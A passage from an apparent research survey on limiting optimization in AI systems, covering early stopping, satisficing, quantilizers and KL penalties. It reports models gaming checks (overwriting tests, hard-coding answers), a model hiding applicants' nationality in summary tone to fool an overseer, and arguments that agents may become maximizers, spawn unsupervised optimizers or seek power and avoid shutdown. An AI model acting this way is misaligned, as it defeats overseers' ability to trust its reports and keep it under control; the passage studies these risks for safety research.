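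The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. With the stopping rule, it never fell. The experimenters knew the true reward, so they could give the rule the correct angle, which designers normally can't do.

The rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the world. The table gives the losses for one of the two optimization methods. The other method's means and medians were within about two percentage points of these.

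| World | Mean loss | Median loss | A quarter of cases lost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 10% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% | 39% |
| Grids | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% | 68% |
| Cliff walk | 44% | 42% | 71% |

Much of this loss comes from the roughly four-fifths of cases in which the true value never fell, where stopping early can only lose value. In the random worlds, at least half the cases lost almost nothing, so the 10% average loss came from large losses in a minority of cases.

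Even when the true reward would otherwise have fallen, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. A line fitted to those cases suggests that stopping broke even only when the fall it prevented was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, but the result is plausible for a rule that stops as soon as any candidate reward might fall. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to gather more information about the true reward, narrow θ, and continue training. That would use expensive human judgment at the point where the candidate rewards begin to conflict.

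### Stopping language model training

The exact rule is hard to apply to a language model because every unfinished text is a different situation. Developers could estimate the frequencies from samples, but the estimates would be noisy and take a lot of computation. Researchers working on language models instead look for signs that reward hacking has begun or soon will.

There may be little time to react. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks the proxy reward and the true reward separately on number puzzles, using the true reward only for monitoring. After fine-tuning on examples that included some hacks, most of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from almost no hacking to exploiting the proxy within 100 training steps. Two of them reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1 8B received the same fine-tuning but stayed near zero throughout.

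*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a fixed number of steps is also a poor stopping rule. In its 325 training runs on programming problems, models could earn full reward by solving a problem or by exploiting a loophole, such as overwriting the tests. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the loophole. Onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and a model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach it.

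Their simulator learns from a few small training runs how hacking spreads from one problem to another. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median onset of hacking for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. Four orderings chosen this way delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Before onset, models trained on the chosen orderings produced correct code without hacking more often, by a relative 4.7%.

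So a better training setup can allow more useful learning before training has to stop. But the definition of onset is much too lenient for a safety limit, because half the answers are already hacks by then. Developers worried about serious harm would have to stop far earlier, when hacks are rare and harder to measure.

Another option is to stop a run when the model's score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, then keep the best saved version, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do in *EvalStop*. In simulations, this caught 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all the hacking runs but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs.

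These numbers come from artificial training curves. Zhang and colleagues built the hacking runs to peak and then decline on the evaluation, which is the pattern their method detects, so the results give little evidence about hacks that also fool the evaluation. Being able to return to a saved version is still an advantage over Karwowski and colleagues' rule, which has to stop training before any decline. If training takes place somewhere the model can do no lasting damage, developers can train slightly past the peak and then go back to an earlier version.

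*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a warning sign that doesn't require a true score. It measures the share of responses during training that are statistical outliers compared with those from before reinforcement learning, using the internal representations of a specially trained reward model. On Llama 2 7B, stopping on this basis substantially improved the results with a standard reward model and did better than a penalty on KL divergence. As with the unfamiliarity penalty for best-of-N, though, a harmful response that looks ordinary would go undetected.

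All these methods depend on training doing some good before it does harm. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cautions that reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. As with best-of-N, no amount of optimization helps if the proxy favors worse outputs from the start.

### Limiting the planning horizon instead

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers argue that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and they don't expect the safety benefit to justify that restriction. Their examples are satisficers and quantilizers, which limit optimization when an agent chooses its actions. They don't discuss early stopping there, but the same objection could apply to it. They see more promise in limiting how far ahead training optimizes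 and having an overseer approve individual steps.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to set up a reward hack several steps in advance. MONA credits each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA on the same feedback earned a lower measured reward but did much better on separate tests of whether the code worked.

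The losses that Karwowski and colleagues measured partly support DeepMind's judgment. They show that a cautious limit can cause large losses, even in tiny worlds and with the correct θ. But those losses come from guarding against every true reward within that angle. A developer with a reasonable measure of the true value can stop near its peak, and then early stopping improves the result. The losses of 10% to 44% are therefore better evidence of how much is lost by not knowing the true value than of how much is lost by limiting optimization in general. Since the experiments used small worlds, there is also no reason to expect the same percentages for a frontier model.

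MONA also limits performance, because agents trained with it can't easily learn a brilliant strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems. A short horizon may also do little without good approval. Karwowski and colleagues found smaller falls in agents that gave less weight to future rewards, but the correlation was only 0.07. Farquhar and colleagues tested a grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Longer horizons made this cheating more likely, but when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

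Karwowski and colleagues' rule depends on a bound on how wrong the score is overall, while MONA depends on an overseer who can judge each step without using that step's results. In a loan-approval task, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, and the hacking returned. The model hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the copy detected it. MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect.

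## Settling for good enough

Search budgets and stopping rules end a search while the score could still rise. Designers can instead change the goal so that the system gains less by continuing once it has done well enough. This is called satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. The word now covers several designs that behave quite differently.

### Ceilings, thresholds and targets

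Take the task of painting one car pink, and suppose each paint job has an independent 10% chance of failing.

One design caps the score. The system gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. But a system that maximizes its expected score still keeps painting to raise the chance that at least one car is pink, as the less mild system did in the opening example. Rewarding exactly one pink car doesn't fix this, because the system can always become slightly more certain, for instance by counting the cars again.

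Another design lets the system carry out any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. A third sets a target range, such as 0.95 to 0.97, and rejects plans that score above or below it.

| Plan | Expected score | Ceiling, maximized | Threshold of 0.95 | Target of 0.95 to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint one car, with one attempt at repair | 0.96 | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
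| Paint four cars | 0.9999 | Rejected | Allowed | Rejected |
| Paint every car within reach | Almost 1 | Chosen | Allowed | Rejected |
| Paint every car with probability 0.96, otherwise do nothing | 0.96 | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |

The threshold permits extreme plans without requiring them. The target range rules out choosing an extreme plan outright, but it applies only to the average, so it still permits a weighted coin toss that could select that plan.

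A long shot can also meet a threshold on the expected score. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reader imagines an agent that needs an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. A gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. If the score were capped at 9 paperclips, the same gamble would have an expected score of practically zero.

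How a threshold system behaves therefore depends on how it picks among the plans that pass. Suppose it samples plans from a trusted source and takes the first one that passes. If 1 plan in 100 passes, no plan becomes more than 100 times likelier than at the source, the same bound as for best-of-100. The risk from the one-in-a-million harmful plan is then at most 1 in 10,000. On a harder task, where only one plan in a million passes, the bound on that risk rises to 1 and no longer limits anything. The same threshold can thus be mild for one task and severe for another. If the system instead ranks all the plans and takes the top one, it is a maximizer, even though it obeys the threshold.

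### How a satisficer can turn into a maximizer

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. With U for the score, his argument rests on the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so it does at least as well in expectation as a satisficer, which sometimes takes a lower one. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would pass the threshold, it could therefore also pass by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This may be simpler for a system that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximizers. That exception could matter in practice,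 since a modest plan may succeed more reliably if it provokes less opposition.

A reader's example that Armstrong added to his post shows that a satisficer sometimes has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally needs an expected total of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn it down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would turn it down, which raises her expected total to 9.

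Sally's trouble arises because she judges each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the first prize without rewriting herself. She has to play exactly like a maximizer only because her target equals the best result available. With a target of 8.8, refusing the first prize 60% of the time would be enough.

I think the title of the post is therefore too strong. A satisficer that already expects to pass its threshold gains nothing from becoming a maximizer, but its rule doesn't discourage the change either. *Mild optimization* more carefully calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of its current way of deciding but can also approve of others.

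A target range gives some protection here. An agent that must make between 8 and 11 paperclips has a reason not to hand the job to a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot. It could still hand the job to a system that takes extreme measures to make sure the count stays between 8 and 11.

### Counting delegated search

A satisficer can also produce a maximizer without modifying itself, by building or starting another system. Another of Armstrong's readers worried about a satisficer that creates a maximizer to gather resources, then reaches its own threshold and stops while the maximizer keeps running unsupervised.

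This gets around a search budget in the same way. Suppose an agent may compare only 100 plans, and one of them is to run a program that compares a million. The agent stays within its budget, but a much larger search determines what happens in the world. The best-of-N bound still holds if "harmful plans" includes plans that cause harm through something they start. But the source may propose such plans far more often than once in a million draws, which would make the bound much weaker than it looked.

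A stable limit would have to count the search done by anything the agent builds, including optimizers that arise as a side effect. *Mild optimization* includes this requirement but suggests that building an equally mild system might be acceptable. It also calls for a degree of mildness that designers can adjust and that stays where they set it.

It's hard to say what should count as an optimizer. A thermostat is a very simple one, since it forces a room to a particular temperature, so a ban on building optimizers would have to either forbid thermostats or draw a line somewhere above them. Quantilizers are a partial answer because they are less likely than plain satisficers to turn into maximizers. According to the entry, a plain satisficer is guaranteed to stay mild only if every step of its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms and it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

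### Why most goals favor keeping options open

Even a satisficer that never builds anything may tend to keep itself running and gather resources. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, trace this tendency to the number of outcomes an agent can reach by keeping power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. The three endings can have the values 10, 5 and 0 in any order, so there are six possible goals. The table shows how often Pac-Man dies under different decision rules. The Boltzmann chooser has a temperature of 1, the satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top two-thirds.

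| Decision rule | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Boltzmann chooser | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 33% |
| Satisficer or quantilizer | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The proof for the maximizer works by swapping values:

1. Take any goal for which Pac-Man chooses the ghost.
2. Swap the value of death with the value of the cherry, and he chooses the cherry. Swap it with the value of the apple, and he chooses the apple.
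3. These swaps never produce the same new goal twice, even from different starting goals.
4. So for every goal that leads to death, at least two lead to survival.

If going right led to 500 endings instead of two, at least 500 goals would favor survival for each one that favored death. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if reassigning values redirects its choices in this way. They prove the general result for any rule, including satisficing, that depends only on the expected values of the available options.

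For the satisficer the result is weaker than it sounds. It favors survival for two of the six goals and is evenly split on the other four. (A caption in the paper gives two-thirds for the satisficer too, but that overlooks the ties.)

The last column shows why settling for less doesn't help. Across the six goals, each ending gets each value equally often, so a rule that looks only at values must choose each ending equally often overall. Optimization pressure changes how closely the choice follows the goal but not the average, and even random choice has the same tendency. For the same reason, we can learn little from the theorem about whether an agent pursues power with any determination.

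The theorem's assumptions limit what it shows. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling a fixed set of values among the outcomes, with every shuffle counted equally. Designers don't choose goals by shuffling, so the theorem gives no probability that a real system will seek power. The theorem also assumes that the larger set of outcomes contains matching copies of the smaller one and that the number of options is finite.

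The results for quantilizers and best-of-N also assume a uniform base distribution, which removes the main protection these methods offer. If plans to avoid shutdown instead come up once in 1,000 draws from a trusted base distribution, best-of-10 picks one at most 1% of the time, whatever the goal and however many such plans exist.

What the agent is choosing between also matters. Suppose that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player dies unless the first move is down the ladder. A rule that can be redirected only among the five first moves will, for most goals, pick one of the other four, and the player will die. The player tends to survive only if the rule can be redirected among later outcomes.

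The argument becomes speculative for trained systems. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't train agents to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward couldn't redirect them to later rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since methods are useful because they can train agents for many tasks. That is plausible, but they also acknowledge that a trained network may not pursue the reward it was trained on, and they say they haven't proved that anyone will build misaligned, power-seeking AI.

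### Planning to hit a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for agents with target ranges, called aspirations. A shopper's aspiration might be to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't combine the fruit and the money into a single score, and it doesn't try to maximize any of the totals.

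The algorithm is easiest to follow with one quantity. Suppose an agent should bring home 5 apples on average. First it works out the lowest and highest expected total that each action allows. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a candidate action by any method the designers like. Suppose this is a trip to the north orchard, which allows between 6 and 10 apples. The closest it can get to 5 there is 6.
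2. It finds an action that errs in the other direction, such as the south orchard, which allows 0 to 4. It tosses a fair coin between aiming for 6 in the north and 4 in the south, which averages 5.
3. If the candidate's range already includes 5, no coin is needed. Say the east orchard allows 3 to 8, because its gate is equally likely to be closed (1 to 4 apples) or open (5 to 12). The agent goes there aiming for 5, which is two-fifths of the way up the range.
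4. When it sees the gate, it keeps its place in the new range. Two-fifths of the way up is 2.2 apples if the gate is closed and 7.8 if it is open, which again averages 5.

The agent repeats this until the task ends. Dima and colleagues prove that it meets any achievable aspiration in expectation, and that its computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world with finitely many situations, none of which can recur. When the aspiration covers several quantities, the agent also needs a set of reference policies whose results surround the target. Dima and colleagues have not proven a limit on how long it takes to find these policies, but their tests on small random environments were encouraging.

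In the single-quantity version, the agent must compute the maximizing and minimizing policies to learn what it can achieve, so the method limits what the agent chooses but not how hard it plans. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a greenhouse controller with a target of 20°C could satisfy it by tossing a coin to choose between 0°C and 40°C.

The safety therefore has to come mostly from step 1, where the agent is free to choose. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for that choice, including low variance, few side effects and staying close to a default policy. They recommend that the agent favor options that score well but keep some randomness, since strictly minimizing variance, side effects or distance from the default would bring back the problems of optimization. They also suggest that random choice is a useful safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be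 special in a harmful way. The Pac-Man example casts doubt on this. If most of the adequate plans involve keeping power, a random one probably will too.

One of their criteria, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about, so penalizing it counteracts the advantage that power has in Turner and Tadepalli's argument. Their theorem also doesn't apply, because the agent no longer looks only at expected values. But in the Pac-Man example, this criterion favors being eaten by the ghost, since death leaves only one future. A criterion like this has to be weighed against whatever the agent needs power for.

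Delegation remains a problem because the agent evaluates starting a powerful optimizer like any other action, and finds it acceptable if the expected total meets the target. Only the secondary criteria could then rule it out.

### Language models on balancing tasks

A designer can also give a language model a bounded target in its instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In the simplest relevant task, the model keeps one quantity near a target while random changes push it up and down. At each step, the model chooses how much to add, and it loses points whenever the quantity is more than 10 units from the target. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps for each task.

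Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they sometimes pushed one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within a few units of its target of 100 while the second ended 10,978 units too high. On the second-to-last step, the model added another 325 units, which earned it 325 points and lost it about 110,000.

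In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behavior to a runaway optimizer but do not settle on a cause. One of their hypotheses is that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The most extreme run fits this hypothesis better than it fits maximization. The model's additions climbed in steps of five, from 15, 20 and 25 up to 315, 320 and 325, with occasional interruptions. An agent trying to maximize the quantity could have added a million units at once.

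The study reports no overall failure rates, and the researchers identified the patterns by hand, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are. Newer models may do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most state-of-the-art models keep to their goals under standard adversarial pressure. But when the models were given a history in which a weaker agent had drifted, they often continued the drift, which is consistent with the copying hypothesis. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes similarly uneven results in a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, with no clear link to how full its context window was.

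A target in a prompt is a much weaker limit than a target in a decision algorithm. The aspiration algorithm checks every choice against the target. A language model must have learned to follow it, and its training may have taught it to keep going instead. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on examples of different lengths. On one text-editing task, an agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds of work. A version trained on examples up to twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23.1 rounds. On a web-scraping task, the second agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then got stuck correcting it or broke the script. This persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from its mistakes.

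## Staying close to a trusted source of actions

The safety bound for a threshold system that samples plans from a trusted source depends on the share of plans that pass the threshold. A quantilizer fixes that share in advance. It ranks the options in a base distribution by proxy score, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to options that the base distribution could have produced.

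Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a more precise form of satisficing. The base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. In an example from MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, a person asked to reduce cancer rates would hardly ever do so by spreading another fatal disease, so a quantilizer built on human actions would rarely do so either, however well that plan scored. MIRI added that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution makes such delegation rare.

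### Why harm grows at most 1/q-fold

Let Q(a) be the base probability of option a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The options in the top fraction have a combined base probability of q. The quantilizer drops everything else and scales these up to sum to 1, which means dividing each by q. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets a little less.) For any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative,

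$$P(a)\le \frac{Q(a)}{q}\ \text{ for every } a,\quad\text{so}\quad \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)$$

The designers don't have to know what the harm is or which options cause it. The imaginary source proposes a harmful plan once in a million draws, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 carries out that plan at most once in 100,000 runs, and one with q = 0.001 at most once in 1,000. At q = 0.000001, the upper bound on the plan's probability is 1, and the quantilizer picks the plan every time if it ranks first. Best-of-N behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

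Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same protection. To guarantee that expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q compared with the trusted source, however harm is distributed across the options, a rule can't make any option more than 1/q times likelier, because all the harm could come from that one option. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by making the top-scoring options 1/q times likelier, in order, until their probabilities add up to 1.

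The blog post *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule from a different assumption. It assumes the designers know only that the proxy score doesn't overestimate the true value by much on average over the base distribution. If the average overestimate is at most 1 point, an option with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 could still have a score 1,000 points too high, and a maximizer might choose it. A quantilizer with a suitable q gives the best guarantee against the least favorable true value, unless no q guarantees a positive result, in which case doing nothing gives the best guarantee.

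### When the score also misses benefits

Taylor's optimality result assumes that whatever the proxy score leaves out can only do harm. Suppose instead that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, because small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. The base distribution would look harmless because its average hidden effect is zero. But the top 10% of actions by proxy score could all come from the harmful half, and a quantilizer sampling from that 10% would then lose 1,000 points on average. MIRI listed this as a known weakness.

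Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the true value is the proxy score plus a hidden part. Carey assumes the demonstrations are good enough that the hidden part averages at least −k across them.

| What the proxy score can miss | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
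|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, benefits of at most c | Quantilizing, with a suitable q | Average score of the top fraction, minus [k + (1 − q)c]/q |
| Harm of at most c, unlimited benefits | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus c, or average demonstrated score minus k |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefits | Imitating | Average demonstrated score minus k |

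Suppose the demonstrations average 50 points, the top 10% average 80 and the top 1% average 90, with k equal to 1 and no hidden benefits. Imitation then guarantees 49 points, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 70, and one with q = 0.01 guarantees −10. If there can also be hidden benefits of up to 5 points, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops from 70 to 25, and plain imitation is the safer choice. An agent that acts in the open world can plausibly do great harm or great good by accident, which would put it in the last row.

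Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy score rewards being far to the right. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over.
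- In Video Pinball, the designer wants a high score without a known trick, which is to trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table forever. The proxy is the plain game score, and the maximizer used the trick.

Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the theory's guarantee applies, because the hidden part there can only reduce the total reward. These results may be partly due to a shortage of data. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network trained on four runs won't match the distribution that the theorem describes.

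### Many decisions in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become ten billion times more likely. After six steps, the limit gives no protection against a sequence that was originally one in a million. To keep the factor for the whole ten-step sequence at 10, the agent would need q ≈ 0.79 at every step, so it could discard only about the worst fifth of its options each time.

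An agent can instead draw whole plans from the base distribution and quantilize once. Suppose it picks two numbers, each evenly spread between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. If it quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are at least 0.875, the average score is 1.875, and some pairs become 64 times likelier. If it quantilizes the pair as a whole with q = 1/8, it picks evenly among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average score drops to 1.67, but no pair becomes more than 8 times likelier. Quantilizing whole pairs with q = 1/64 allows the same 64-fold increase as the step-by-step method and gives a slightly higher average score of 1.88, consistent with Taylor's optimality result.

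Over long tasks, quantilizing the whole plan performs much worse than quantilizing each decision. For example, if a plan consists of 100 unrelated decisions, each with scores on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing each decision with q = 0.1 raises the total by about 175 points. Quantilizing the whole plan with the same q raises it by only about 18, because high-scoring and low-scoring choices mostly cancel out within any one plan.

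Designers can avoid this loss if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of each decision. Step-by-step quantilizing then raises the expected total cost by a factor of at most 1/q, however long the task. But some harm comes only from the combination of decisions. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each trade as a 1 or a 0 and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. If the base distribution is a coin toss, no single trade is more than twice as likely as normal, yet the agent could spell out any million-bit program.

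The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to agents whose actions change the situations they face later. The hidden cost in this version is a penalty attached to each state of the world, and the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

Here R is the proxy reward, and Z_π(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Z_σ(s) is the same share for the trusted policy σ, and η is the largest average penalty that the trusted policy could be incurring. The agent is therefore penalized for the largest factor by which it makes any state more common than the trusted policy does. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find the best such policy exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

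This is an advantage over sampling whole plans, but the agent needs a complete model of its environment and has to describe states in enough detail for the harm to show up in one of them. For the trading agent, each state would have to include the whole record of trades so far. There are 2^1,000,000 possible full records, so running in polynomial time doesn't help.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

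All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, and nobody has a ready-made distribution of safe actions. Human behavior is the obvious candidate, but designers can only collect samples of it. To be 95% confident that people do serious harm less than once in a million actions, designers would need to observe about three million actions in a row with no serious harm.

A safe source also has to be capable of the task. Suppose people would solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts and do serious harm once in a million. A quantilizer that reliably solves the problem needs q to be about 1 in 1,000, so its risk of harm is at most 1 in 1,000. If people would solve it only once in ten million attempts, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer can therefore be useful and provably safe only when good plans are much more common in the base distribution than harmful ones, which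 is probably not the case for problems far beyond human ability.

There is also no general way to choose q. In Carey's setting, the best value depends on k, the average hidden harm in the demonstrations, which designers can't measure directly. Farquhar and colleagues list a similar objection to quantilizing, that it is hard to assess what counts as good enough. They also criticize the broader practice of keeping a policy close to a safe starting policy, because the usual distance measures are unrelated to risk and hard to tune.

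### The KL penalty in language model training

Language model developers use a close relative of quantilizing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. To keep it from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. With U for the reward and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

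$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The exact solution is Boltzmann selection from the starting model, with β as the temperature. If rewards stay within a fixed range, this limits how much more likely any response can become, as a quantilizer does. Real training only approximates this solution, and the penalty itself doesn't enforce the limit. The penalty is an average over all responses, so a policy can make a few responses vastly more likely while the penalty stays small. If developers train in several rounds and penalize only the distance from the previous round's model, the policy can also drift further from the original each round.

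The averaging does the most damage when rewards have a heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, a reward over a million comes up once in 10^18 responses. If a policy produces such responses once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 15 points, ten times the starting average of 1.5, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the enormous rewards are errors, users get almost exactly what they had before. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the chance of those responses only to 1 in 10^16.

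Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that picks at random among options whose reward exceeds a threshold. This is quantilizing, with q equal to the share of options that pass. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. Quantilizing very hard therefore does about as well on average as sampling from the base distribution.

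The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The Boltzmann weight on a response then splits into one factor for its error and another for its true value, so weakening the penalty raises the average of both error and true value. If true value has no upper limit, its average can grow without limit.

Independence matters a great deal here. In one of the paper's examples, the true value follows a bell curve. The reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average, and those errors have light tails and average zero. As the threshold rises, nearly every response that passes is an ordinary one with a large error, and the average true value stops growing at one standard deviation above the mean. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but selection still favors the better end of the ordinary range.)

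To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two small open reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked like a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the Llama model was very unlikely to write it. Using it in even 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence from the Llama model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. So these two reward models show no sign of the heavy-tail problem, although a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences.

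Since small reward models suffer from overoptimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors aren't independent of true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it can create a new error. For instance, a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

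### What an imitator can't rule out

A language model starts as an imitation of human writing, and a policy that stays close to that imitation can still be far from what people would do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model of that person gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

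Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that this gap is hard to close even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and gives less weight to longer ones, halving the weight for each extra bit of description. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened before, preferably one that takes few words to describe.
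2. For every hypothesis about the person, there is a variant that matches it until the event occurs and then switches to a policy with a nearly maximal score. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Until the event occurs, the variant and the original make identical predictions. No amount of past data can favor one over the other.
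4. When the event does occur, the imitator therefore still gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability to the score-seeking policy. An agent can follow that policy from then on with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits at most.

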